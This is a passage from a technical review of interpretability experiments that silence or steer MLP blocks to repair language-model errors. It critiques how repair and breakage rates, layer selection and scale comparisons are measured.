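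The repairs were also concentrated on certain questions. For each Llama-3 question that recovered at all, zeroing any one of 6.5 different MLP blocks, on average, produced the right answer. This would be expected if some answers were nearly tied and almost any disturbance could change them. Han and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing the residual streams at the reworded tokens with those from the original problem, which the model had solved. In Qwen2.5-7B this repaired none of the 60 failures, while zeroing some MLP block repaired 29. They conclude that the failures in Qwen are spread across layers and components. Another possibility is that zeroing often produces the right answer without undoing the original cause. They report no breakage rate for these interventions, which would have helped show how disruptive the zeroing was.

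Their attempts at a lasting repair corrected far fewer failures. Fine-tuning a few layers their analysis had identified recovered 11.3 percent of the failures in Llama-3, 7.2 percent in Qwen2.5 and 4.9 percent in Mistral. Fine-tuning is a different intervention from silencing, so these results do not contradict the sweep, but they suggest that the any-block figures are a poor guide to how repairable the errors are.

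Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025), in *PRAGWORLD*, swept the layers without collecting a failure set first. Their benchmark asks yes-or-no questions about conversations, such as whether someone put the limes in the bedroom, and makes small changes to the conversations that may or may not alter the answer. It has 500 conversations altered by hand and 2,114 produced semi-automatically. They zero one MLP block at a time across token positions and compare accuracy on the whole dataset with the unmodified model's. If accuracy falls they label the layer useful, and if it rises they label it harmful. (Geva and colleagues, whose method they adapt, had zeroed ten consecutive layers at a single position.)

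In Phi-3.5-mini, layers 2, 9 and 16 are reported as useful and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 as harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B, the useful layers are 0, 3 and 13 and the harmful ones are 5, 15, 19 and 20. The change in accuracy is the number of repaired answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the size of the dataset. If silencing a block repairs 50 answers and breaks 50 others, the change is zero, the same as if silencing it had no effect.

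The rule sets no minimum change either. Suppose silencing a block changes whether the model is right on 30 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. The layer would then count as harmful 43 percent of the time and useful 43 percent of the time, and repairs and breakages would tie the rest of the time.

On yes-or-no questions in the hand-altered conversations, Qwen2.5-7B was right 96 percent of the time when the answer was "no" but only 48 percent of the time when it was "yes". Silencing a block that pushes every answer towards "no" could therefore raise accuracy even if the block had nothing to do with following the conversation. Reporting repair and breakage separately for "yes" and "no" questions would show whether this was happening.

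Vashistha and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty on the size of the harmful blocks' outputs. Afterwards, silencing any layer lowered accuracy, so no layer met their definition of harmful. The same thing happened without the penalty, when they instead trained the useful layers to predict the answer more directly. The layers may therefore have stopped being harmful because of the additional training in general.

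### How picking the best layer inflates the repair rate

One block can look best in a sweep even when the layers don't differ. Suppose that silencing any one of 32 blocks repairs 10 percent of errors, and that the experimenter tests each block on 40 wrongly answered questions. The number of repairs per block then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.9. If we treat the layers as independent, the highest of the 32 counts averages 8.3. That is a repair rate of about 21 percent, twice the block's true rate. On a new set of questions, the same block would repair 10 percent on average.

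*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this inflation in a related setting, where a system keeps the best of several proposed changes to itself. When the measurements are unbiased,

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured results across candidates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example h² is 0, σ is 4.7 percentage points and κ is about 2.1 for 32 candidates, which gives an overstatement of 10 points. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) uses the rougher bound σ√(2 ln K) for K candidates, which comes to 12.5 points here.

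The layers' results are not independent, since all are tested on the same questions and, as Han and colleagues' results suggest, some questions are easier to repair than others. This usually reduces the inflation, but trying more variants adds to it. If the experimenter also tries two replacement values and two sets of positions for every layer, there are 128 candidates, and the best would show about 24 percent under the same assumptions. Breakage tends to be underestimated for the same reason, because selecting for low measured breakage tends to pick a block whose measurement happened to come out low.

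Scoring the chosen block on the test part removes both biases, because luck in the search part does not affect the results on new questions. However, using fewer questions makes the score less precise. With 20 test questions and a true repair rate of 70 percent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The experimenter can recover some precision by swapping the two parts, choosing and scoring a block again, and averaging the two scores. If the two searches lead to different blocks, that is also worth reporting.

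Measuring breakage requires a larger panel, since even a small rate may matter. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested its repairs on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks that it had not used to select the repairs. None of the twelve comparisons showed a clear change, but the intervals were wide, with one running from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

Publishing the whole profile also helps, because readers can see how close the other layers came to the top score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this in its layer sweeps because when many layers score nearly the same, ties decide which one comes first. It also removes random directions at each layer for comparison. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* similarly compares its chosen set of late MLP layers with 40 random sets of the same size. For a single block, the other layers in the sweep already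 provide much of this comparison.

Luck of this kind cannot explain Li and colleagues' results, where the lowest repair rate is 68 percent. In the example with 32 equally weak blocks, the best block would reach 30 percent in only about one search in a hundred. Choosing the best block inflates its measured repair rate very little when no other block comes close, as in Llama-3.1-8B. The inflation can be larger when several blocks work about equally well. If five blocks each had a true repair rate of 70 percent and were tested on 40 questions, the best of them would show about 78 percent.

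When silencing any one of several blocks repairs many answers, the location is less certain than the size of the effect. In the Qwen sweep, the repair rates were 72.5 percent for layer 16 and 65.0 percent for layer 12, which would be 29 and 26 questions if the sweep used 40 questions. A difference of three questions is too small to establish that layer 16 is better than layer 12.

Li and colleagues fixed their failure sets in advance, but they do not state in their main text whether they chose each block using separate questions from those used to score it. At least 103 questions qualified in every case, and in at least one case they tested only 40, which left at least 63 available for the search.

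## Testing whether the block causes the error

A repair rate might be high because any disturbance at that depth would have worked, or because silencing the block makes the model switch answers more often, whether they are right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compare MLP silencing with other interventions and also test it on healthy questions, which the model already answers correctly. The table gives the results for their six cases, with the breakage rate and the number of healthy questions in the last column.

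| Model | Task | Layer | Questions evaluated | MLP silenced | Attention silenced | Whole layer silenced | Breakage (MLP silenced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | LogiQA | 39 | 120 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 4.2% of 120 |
| Gemma 4 12B | LogiQA | 29 | 106 | 85.9% | 23.6% | 62.3% | 12.0% of 150 |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT | LogiQA | 29 | 118 | 83.1% | 4.2% | 67.0% | 10.7% of 150 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | PIQA | 10 | 40 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 75.0% | 2.9% of 34 |
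| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Challenge | 20 | 145 | 67.6% | 33.8% | 78.6% | 1.3% of 150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | PIQA | 20 | 150 | 92.0% | 36.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% of 150 |

LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short passages, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Questions in both normally have four answer options, while PIQA questions have two. QAT stands for quantization-aware training, which prepares a model to run with less precise numbers.

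### Silencing attention or the whole layer

In all six cases, silencing the attention block of the same layer works much less well than silencing the MLP. The two would work about equally well if the failures were so finely balanced that any disturbance at that depth could repair them. The difference is largest in Gemma 4 31B, where silencing attention repaired nothing, and smallest in Llama-3.2-3B, where silencing the MLP repaired 98 of 145 questions and silencing attention repaired 49.

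However, if the attention block writes a shorter vector into the residual stream than the MLP does, removing it disturbs the model less. A fairer comparison would subtract a random vector with the same norm as the MLP output. Later blocks can also hide part of attention's role. McGrath and colleagues point out that when an MLP partly undoes what an attention block wrote, the attention block's direct effect on the logits is no longer a good measure of its influence. The low attention rates therefore show that removing attention alone seldom fixes the error, but attention could still contribute to it.

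Silencing the whole layer tests whether the attention and MLP blocks cause the error together. If they do, silencing both should repair at least as many questions as silencing the MLP alone. In Gemma 4 12B, silencing both repaired 66 of 106 questions, while silencing the MLP alone repaired 91, so the attention block seems to help the model reach the right answer once the MLP is silent. The repair rate was also lower in four other cases, but for the pruned Llama model the difference was only two questions out of 150.

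Llama-3.2-3B is the exception. Silencing the whole layer repaired 114 questions, while silencing only the MLP repaired 98, which suggests that attention contributes to some of the errors there. The strength of this evidence depends on which questions each intervention repaired. If whole-layer silencing repaired the same 98 questions and 16 others, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the totals would be the same if whole-layer silencing alone repaired 47 questions and MLP silencing alone repaired 31. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time.

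Tests of single components can miss effects that appear only when several components are disabled together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled attention heads to produce particular language impairments. Fifty of its interventions disabled two or more heads, and none of those heads produced the intended impairment when disabled alone.

### How many repairs chance would produce

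Every answer in the failure set starts out wrong, so an intervention can only repair answers or leave them wrong. Each PIQA question has two options, which makes any switch a repair. An intervention that switched every answer would have a repair rate of 100 percent on PIQA, even if it had nothing to do with the cause of the errors.

Suppose silencing a block changes any answer with probability f, whether or not the answer is right, and that the new answer is equally likely to be any of the other options. With k options,

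repair rate = f / (k − 1)

breakage rate = f

The healthy panel gives an estimate of f. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, breakage was 2.9 percent, so blind switching would repair about 2.9 percent of the failures, but the observed repair rate was 87.5 percent. In Gemma 4 12B, breakage was 12 percent, which would predict a repair rate of 4 percent, but the observed rate was 85.9 percent.

The next table compares the results with two kinds of blind behaviour.

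| Under the intervention | Two options: repair | Two options: breakage | Four options: repair | Four options: breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model always switches | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| The model guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Observed with the MLP silenced | 87.5–92.0% | 0–2.9% | 67.6–90.0% | 1.3–12.0% |

The PIQA repair rates would be hard to interpret without the healthy panel. The four-option repair rates are too high for either kind of blind behaviour to explain, regardless of the amount of breakage.

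Even if the breakage rate is low, the model's wrong answers to the failure set may be easier to change than its answers to the healthy questions, so a mild disturbance would change mostly the wrong ones. However, a disturbance that was as likely to lower the logit margin as to raise it would repair at most about half the failures, and the lowest repair rate in the six cases is 67.6 percent. A disturbance could repair more than half if it merely brought the written answers into line with recognition, as discussed earlier. One way to test this would be to use healthy questions with margins as small as those of the failures.

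### Why the healthy panel needs every answer position

A healthy panel can also miss a bias towards one option. Suppose a block always pushes the model towards A, and the failure set consists of questions on which the model wrote A but the correct answer was B. Silencing the block repairs many of them. If the correct answer to every healthy question is also B, removing the push only strengthens the model's preference for B, so the breakage rate is zero.

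The block's bias toward A shows up only if the panel includes questions whose answer is A. If the panel has 50 healthy questions with answer A and 50 with answer B, and the model gets 15 of the A questions right only because of the bias, then silencing the block makes the model get 15 percent of the panel wrong. With only B questions in the panel, silencing the block would appear harmless.

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, studied such a bias in GPT-2 models, which often choose A whatever the question. They used only test questions whose answer was not A, so that the bias could not produce a correct answer. In their two-option task the answer was therefore always B, and GPT-2 Large chose A every time. They changed one of the vectors stored in an MLP block by subtracting the output direction for A and adding eight times the output direction for B. Accuracy rose to 100 percent, but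 a model that always answered B would have scored the same. The edited models also scored between 79 and 91 percent on the original task, without answer options. This checks for general damage, but it does not show whether the edited models could still choose A when A was right.

The sign errors in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* show how much the choice of examples in the healthy panel can matter. In 14 held-out errors, Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly written a minus sign in an integration problem. Subtracting a direction associated with writing a minus sign changed the sign in 13 of them. The same intervention broke none of 72 correct plus signs, but it did break correct minus signs. Testing only on plus signs would not have revealed this damage. In Mistral-Small, the intervention broke both kinds of correct answer.

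A balanced panel is not always possible. On the integration problems, Qwen2.5-72B never wrote a plus at the sign under study, so all 75 of its correct answers were minuses. An experimenter therefore cannot use those answers to test whether the intervention leaves a correct plus unchanged.

With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can move the right answer instead. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) made four versions of each question, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and found that some models tended to avoid D. To build a healthy panel, the experimenter would run the unmodified model on all four versions and draw the same number of correctly answered questions for each position. Using every correctly answered question would underrepresent the positions the model avoids. The paper notes that this method cannot distinguish a preference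 for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. Changing the labels while keeping the order would help separate the two.

Li and colleagues do not break down their repair or breakage rates by answer position in their main text, so some of their repairs could come from removing the model's preference for one answer position.

### How precise the rates are

The rates come from panels of different sizes. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for a measured share p of n questions:

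centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when p is near 0 or 100 percent. For 1 broken answer out of 34, it gives a lower limit of −2.7 percent, and for 0 out of 150, it gives an interval of zero width.

| Result | Measured rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
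| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 35 of 40 repaired | 87.5% | 73.9–94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1 of 34 broken | 2.9% | 0.5–14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B pruned, 0 of 150 broken | 0.0% | 0.0–2.5% |

Qwen's repair rate is high even at the lower limit. Qwen's breakage rate is much less certain. The data are compatible with a true rate of 12 percent, like that measured in Gemma 4 12B, so we can't conclude that silencing does less damage in Qwen than in Gemma. In the pruned Llama model, the larger panel makes a breakage rate above a few percent unlikely.

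These intervals account only for the uncertainty from testing a sample of questions. They do not correct for choosing the best-scoring layer, and they apply only to questions like those in the panel.

### Pushing the block in both directions

Silencing does not test whether the block can produce an error in a question that the model normally gets right. Li and colleagues address this by pushing the block's activations in opposite directions along a vector v:

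for questions in the failure set: activation − αv

for questions in the healthy panel: activation + αv

They tried doses α of 2, 4 and 8 and report one selected dose for each result.

| Model | Task | Layer | Failures rescued | Healthy answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | LogiQA | 29 | 95.0% of 40 (−4v) | 97.5% of 40 (+4v) |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT | LogiQA | 29 | 97.5% of 40 (−8v) | 95.0% of 40 (+4v) |
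| Gemma 4 31B | LogiQA | 39 | 92.5% of 40 (−4v) | 27.5% of 40 (+2v) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Challenge | 20 | 91.7% of 24 (−8v) | 32.5% of 40 (+8v) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PIQA | 18 | 42.5% of 40 (−4v) | 90.0% of 40 (+8v) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PIQA | 28 | 70.0% of 20 (−8v) | 10.0% of 40 (+8v) |

Only the first four rows match cases in the silencing table. The last two involve different Qwen models, so the two-way test does not confirm the silencing results for Qwen2.5-0.5B or the pruned Llama model.

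The four-option rescue rates are far above what random guessing would produce. The two PIQA rates are less convincing, because a push that made the model guess would rescue about half the failures. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the push rescued 17 of 40, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rescued 14 of 20, but this was the best result from three doses. If the model guessed independently at each dose, the best of the three would average about 59 percent and would reach 70 percent or more about 16 percent of the time. However, pushing this model just as hard in the opposite direction broke only 4 of 40 healthy answers, so a push of that size does not generally make it guess.

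How much the test shows also depends on the choice of v, which Li and colleagues do not explain in their main text. If v were the difference between the output directions of the wrong and right answers, subtracting it would supply the right answer directly, as in the experiment by Ruscio and Thompson described earlier. A rescue would then be weak evidence that the block had caused the original error. If v came from comparing the block's output on failures with its output on healthy questions, a rescue would be better evidence of the block's own contribution.

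A random vector of the same size would show whether the direction matters. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison for the two-way test. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, made it for Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. They used questions that assume a falsehood, such as one asking for the population of "London, capital of France". In 25 wrong answers, they could read the true name in the model's internal states. They then removed the direction of the false name, using v̂ for that direction scaled to length 1 and h for the residual stream:

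h_new = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Human annotators judged that removing the direction of the false name at every token position in layers 19 to 29 corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 7 answers but corrected none. If the two directions had been equally effective, the chance that all 11 corrections would come from the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^11, or about 0.1 percent. Removing the direction of the true name changed 12 answers and also corrected none. This makes it less likely that a general disturbance explains the corrections, although removing the direction of the false name changed more answers, 22 in all.

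Davide and Collovà also removed the true name's direction on 116 prompts the model had answered correctly. The true name disappeared from 99 of the answers, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction. They treat this as a check that the method works, since removing a name's direction should make the model less likely to write that name. The errors Li and colleagues induced might have a similarly simple explanation if v is close to the output directions of the answers.

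*An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes a subtler problem, in which an experiment seems to find a cause in a block that had no role in the original computation. This can happen when the vector being tested is the sum of two parts, v = v_irrelevant + v_dormant. The block's activations vary with the answer along v_irrelevant, but the rest of the network does not use that part. Changes along v_dormant can affect the output, but the block does not normally use that part. The combined vector v therefore appears to track the answer because of v_irrelevant, and pushing along v changes the output because of v_dormant.

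Silencing is less vulnerable to this illusion because it removes only what the block actually wrote. The two-way test leaves the rest of the block's output in place, so it is less likely to succeed just because a whole block is missing. The evidence is therefore strongest in the four cases that have both tests. It would be stronger if the model still ranked the right option first after the push that made it write a wrong one. The induced error would then be the same kind as the errors in the failure set.

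A low rate of induced errors is harder to interpret, because the block may have little influence or the push may be too weak to overcome large margins in the correct answers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the layers that write the sign were as easy to locate in Phi-4 as in the other models, but the same kind of push changed almost none of Phi-4's errors. The written sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, and about 15 layers contributed to that lead.

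### Repeating the repair with 32 units

Another way to check whether a repair comes from general disruption is to leave most of the block intact. An MLP block consists of many units, often called neurons, and its output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k_m w_m

Here m is the number of units, w_n is the fixed vector that unit n writes, and k_n is how active the unit is on the current input. A block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units. If silencing a few of them repairs almost as many answers as silencing the whole block, the repair cannot come from silencing the other units.

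Li and colleagues selected 32 units by direction and compared their repair rate with that of the whole block. In four of the six cases, these units recovered at least 87.5 percent of the block's effect. If the whole block repairs 90 percent of the failures, for example, the 32 units would repair at least about 79 percent.

In the other two cases, the selected units recovered only 5.6 and 34.3 percent of the block's effect. Silencing whole blocks repaired between 67.6 and 92.0 percent of the failures, so in the weaker case the 32 units repaired roughly 4 or 5 percent. The effect may involve many more units in those blocks, the selection rule may have missed the important ones, or the repair may require the larger disturbance of silencing the whole block.

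Randomly chosen sets of 32 units had little effect, which shows that the choice of units matters. But the selected units accounted for 13.5 to 19.7 percent of the block's output, while 32 random units out of 14,336 would account for about 0.2 percent on average, so the random sets were a much smaller disturbance. A closer comparison would use other units that contribute as much to the output as the selected ones, but in different directions.

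Even an effect concentrated in very few units does not show what those units do. Li and Gao identified a single unit in GPT-2 Large as promoting the answer A in all their datasets. Silencing such a unit could correct the model on many questions whose answer is not A, even though the unit responds to the multiple-choice format and not to the right answer.

### What the controls establish for one case

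The evidence from silencing and the two-way test is most consistent for Gemma 4 12B. Silencing the MLP block in layer 29 repaired 91 of 106 failures and broke 18 of 150 correct answers. Silencing attention repaired only 25 failures. Pushing the MLP block's activations in one direction repaired 38 of 40 failures, and pushing them in the other broke 39 of 40 correct answers. This is good evidence that the block's output helps cause most of the errors in this failure set, and that a change in this block can be enough to make a right answer wrong.

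However, the error may not begin in layer 29. An earlier block could have written the wrong option into the residual stream, and the layer 29 MLP could then have strengthened it. Silencing that MLP would repair the answer in either case, so an experimenter would have to trace the block's input back to its source to distinguish them.

The controls also do not show whether the block suppresses right answers or favours a particular letter. The 18 broken answers could help settle this. If the same letter was the right answer in most of these 18 cases and the model's original wrong answer in most of the failures that silencing fixed, the block probably favours that letter. If the letters in both groups were spread evenly over the four options, a simple letter bias would be unlikely.

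## Repeating the test on models of other sizes and families

Li and colleagues found a block that repairs most failures in models from 0.5 billion to 31 billion parameters. One might say that their result "holds across scale", but this could mean three different things:

- Existence: in each model, a search finds some MLP block whose silencing repairs most of the failure set.
- Location: the block lies at a similar relative depth in each model.
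- Transfer: a fix found in one model works unchanged in another.

The repeated tests check whether each model has a block that corrects a wrong answer when silenced. The researchers report such blocks from layer 10 to layer 39 and say that their results do not imply "a universal layer". The existence of such a block is the easiest of the three claims to satisfy, because each new model gets its own search over all the layers, whereas a fix that transfers has to work on a new model at the first attempt.

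### What the six cases can show

In the six cases, every model above 8 billion parameters is a Gemma model tested on LogiQA. The smaller models are Qwen and Llama models tested on PIQA or ARC-Challenge. Size, family and task therefore change together, and we couldn't attribute a trend in the repair rates to any one of them.

The best comparison is between Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B, which belong to the same family and were tested on the same task. Silencing the MLP block repaired 86 percent of failures in the 12B model and 90 percent in the 31B model, a difference well within sampling error. But in the two-way test, pushing the block towards the error made 97.5 percent of correct answers wrong in the 12B model and only 27.5 percent in the 31B model. The doses differed, so model size may not explain this gap. The similar repair rates still do not establish that the block plays the same role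 in both models.

Two of the six cases are weaker evidence than the other four. Gemma 4 12B QAT is a variant of Gemma 4 12B, and a repair at the same layer works for both. This helps check that the result survives a change in training, but the variant is not a second independent model. In the pruned Llama-3.1-8B, pruning caused the failures. That case shows that damage to a model can produce errors that a single-block repair fixes, but an intact model of the same size may not make such errors. Two of the four remaining models are Gemma models.

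Even six independent successes would be consistent with many exceptions. If a suitable block existed in only 61 percent of such cases, six randomly chosen cases would all succeed about 5 percent of the time. Four randomly chosen cases would all succeed equally often if the share were only 47 percent. The six may also not be a random sample, since Li and colleagues do not explain in their main text how they chose them or whether other searches failed.

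Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B come close to a scale series because they are three sizes of one family tested on one task. However, the two larger models appear only in the two-way test, and the main text gives silencing results but no two-way results for the smallest, so no measurement covers all three.

### What a proper scale series would hold fixed

A proper series would use models of several sizes from one family, trained on the same data and at the same stage of training. It would also keep the task, prompts, grading, numerical precision, replacement value and search rule the same.

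In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) run a similar test on attention heads in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Gupta and colleagues zero the heads that retrieve the name and measure how much the margin of Mary over John falls.

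Zeroing ten heads removes a different amount in each model, so the models are compared at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the 410M model, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss. In the 12B model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. Part of the reason is that some other heads normally lower the right name's logit, and they do this less once the retrieving heads are gone. In the intact models, these suppressing heads subtracted an amount equal to about 25 percent of the final margin at 410M and about 5 percent at 12B, so the 12B model could recover less through reduced suppression.

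These results concern attention heads and a task that does not start from wrong answers, so they don't predict what silencing an MLP block would repair. But they show that the rest of the network can respond very differently in models of different sizes, and a repair rate depends on that response as well as on the block's own output.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when models do worse than chance on a task. Replacing the first MLP block raised the measured score in all five Pythia models tested, by 1.81 at 70M, 0.77 at 160M, 0.15 at 410M, 0.49 at 1B and 0.37 at 1.4B. Someone who had tested only the three smallest models might have concluded that the effect disappears with size.

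Keeping the questions the same is harder, because larger models fail on different ones. Venkatesh (2026) shows how much this can matter in *Architecture, Not Scale*. He counted how many attention heads he had to remove from three Pythia models to cut their accuracy on factual questions by 80 percent.

| Model | Facts that this model knew | The 84 facts that all three knew |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 heads | 135 heads |
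| Pythia-1.4B | 36 heads | 50 heads |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 heads | 93 heads |

Recall seems to become much more concentrated as models grow when each model is tested on its own facts, but there is no such trend on the shared facts. For failure sets, the equivalent control would use only questions that every model in the series recognizes correctly and answers wrongly. Few questions may qualify, so it would make sense to also report results for each model's own failures.

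Venkatesh's results also give reason to doubt that location stays the same within a family. Silencing all attention in the first layer reduced accuracy on factual questions by 36 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by 97 and 93 percent in the 1.5B and 7B models. The first layer feeds everything after it, so these drops may partly reflect general damage. He also found that Qwen models depend on fewer heads than Pythia models. He attributes this to the design of their attention blocks, but concedes that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

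If no single family has enough sizes to estimate a trend, several families can be combined. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) estimates how a measurement changes for each tenfold increase in parameters, then resamples whole families to see how much the trend depends on which ones are included. With only three families, as in the six cases, the result would be very uncertain.

Labels such as "localized" can also exaggerate differences between sizes. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) blocks certain attention connections in a 0.5B and a 7B model, first in all layers and then in one third of the layers at a time. In the 0.5B model, blocking the first third gave 39.4 of the 44.2 points gained from blocking all layers, and the paper labels the effect "localized". In the 7B model, the first third gave 43.7 of 89.3 points, just under the half required for that label. The paper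 therefore labels the effect "distributed", although the other two thirds gave only 4.3 and 0.5 points. The tests also blocked different connections in the two models. Comparing the results layer by layer would be more informative than comparing the labels.

### List counting in seven models

Ait Hou and colleagues give the same 1,300 prompts to seven instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests). Each prompt asks how many items are in a bracketed list. The lists contain common words, rare words, words from one foreign language, words from several languages, or random strings, with 20 lists of each type at each length from 3 to 15.

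Several models often give an even answer when a list has an odd number of items. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right for all lists of 10 items but only 5 percent of lists of 11, where it usually answered 12. It was right for 85 percent of lists of 14 and none of the lists of 15.

The table compares accuracy on lengths 10, 12 and 14 with accuracy on lengths 11, 13 and 15. The last column uses a separate set of 520 common-word lists and shows how often a linear probe read the true count from the last layer when the model's answer was wrong.

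| Model | Even minus odd accuracy | Typical error | True count readable when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +40 points | Nearby even number | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 points | Even number | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +36 points | Nearby even number | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | Nearby even number | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10 points | Weaker form of the same | 86% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points | A few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
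| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | Too low | 96% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels had an accuracy of about 7 percent. Always guessing the most common true count among the errors would give an accuracy of 11 to 26 percent. So the probes found information about the count in every model. When asked to list the items before giving the total, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B were right at least 98 percent of the time.

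Every model counted random strings better than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings take about four times as many tokens per item. This does not fit the usual explanation that models lose count because the tokenizer splits words into pieces. The strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Neither size nor family determines the type of error. OLMo 2 32B is as large as Qwen2.5-32B but has no clear preference for even numbers. Gemma 2 9B does not share the pattern of Gemma 2 27B. It gives the same middling number for many longer lists and does better on odd lengths because that number is sometimes right. Llama 3.1 8B counts too low, like the 70B version. The two largest models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, so they differed from the others in precision as well as size.

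Training stage also affects the gap between even and odd lengths. On common words, the advantage of even over odd lengths was 47 points in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and 77 points after instruction tuning. Mixing base and instruction-tuned models in a scale series could make this difference look like an effect of size.

### Multiplying an MLP output by −0.5

Ait Hou and colleagues then test whether models with the same error respond to the same fix. They multiply the output of one late MLP block by −0.5:

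h_after = h_before + attention output − 0.5 × MLP output

Multiplying a block's output by −0.5 reverses its direct contribution and halves it, whereas silencing only removes it. Suppose the block directly adds −2.0 to the logit margin. Silencing it raises the margin by 2.0, while multiplying its output by −0.5 raises the margin by 3.0. The multiplication may therefore repair errors that silencing would not.

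The researchers examined eight errors in Qwen2.5-32B that they call near misses. At each of 16 late layers, they tried replacing the MLP output with zeros and multiplying it by −0.5. The best combination, multiplying by −0.5 at layer 52, repaired six of the eight errors. For Gemma 2 27B, an early test on eight errors suggested a repair rate of about 69 percent.

They then tested the intervention on all errors at lengths 11, 13 and 15 from the common-word lists used for the probes. In each model, they applied −0.5 to each of 16 late blocks in turn. They split the errors randomly in half, chose the block with the highest repair rate on one half, and scored it on the other. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the scores.

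| Model | Errors | Average repair rate on the other half | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 102 | 20% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 103 | 25% | 5 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 5.5% | 2.2 points |

The 20 splits reuse the same errors, so they aren't 20 independent tests. But with about 100 errors per model, the difference between Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

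The small samples overstated the effect partly because Ait Hou and colleagues chose the best of many combinations after testing them all on the same few errors. If each of the 32 combinations tried on Qwen2.5-32B truly repaired 20 percent of errors, and their results were independent, the best would repair 4.2 of eight on average, or 52 percent. It would repair six or more only about 4 percent of the time, so selection may not be the whole explanation. The near misses may also have been easier to repair than typical errors.

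The search also pointed to several different layers. In the eight original errors, the MLP at layer 62 pushed most strongly towards the wrong digit, but changing layer 52 repaired the most errors. In the larger test, searches on the split halves most often selected layer 49.

On Qwen, the intervention repaired 84 answers and broke 182. If both counts come from the 1,300 prompts given to Qwen2.5-32B, it repaired about 22 percent of the wrong answers and broke about 20 percent of the right ones. A model that switched at random among many numbers would repair a much smaller share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it broke, so the intervention probably does more than add random disturbance. But the 20 percent breakage rate is well above the 0 to 12 percent in the six silencing cases, and the overall effect is harmful.

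Ait Hou and colleagues also multiplied the output of layer 52 by factors from 0 to 1.25. Across this range, accuracy rose from 75.5 to 86.5 percent on even lengths and fell from 65.3 to 58.1 percent on odd ones. Averaging their accuracy grid gives about 84 percent on even lengths and 59 percent on odd ones for the unmodified model, so the figures of 75.5 and 65.3 percent probably come from silencing the block completely. If so, silencing it added about 46 correct answers on odd lengths and lost about 52 on even ones, so the total barely changed.

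The near-zero result in Gemma is limited evidence against transfer, and it does not rule out a single-block repair in that model. The layer could differ between models, and only the factor of −0.5 stayed the same. That factor came from errors in Qwen, so another might work better in Gemma. A block before the last 16 layers might also work better.

The fix did work in one model outside the Qwen family, Mistral-Small-24B, where it repaired 28 percent of held-out errors, slightly more than in either Qwen model. Ait Hou and colleagues had predicted that it would fail there, because the model's wrong answers were not concentrated on a few neighbouring numbers. Neither the type of error nor how concentrated the wrong answers were predicted where the fix would work.

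### Why the same wrong answer can have different causes

A model's answer depends on the sum of many contributions, and different combinations of contributions can produce the same answer. For example, suppose two hypothetical models both start with a margin of +1.5 for the right count. One has a single block that adds −2.0, and the other has 20 blocks that add −0.1 each, so both end at −0.5 and give the same wrong answer. If the remaining blocks behave as before, silencing the single block in the first model raises the margin to +1.5, while silencing any one of the 20 blocks in the second raises it only to −0.4, which leaves the answer wrong.

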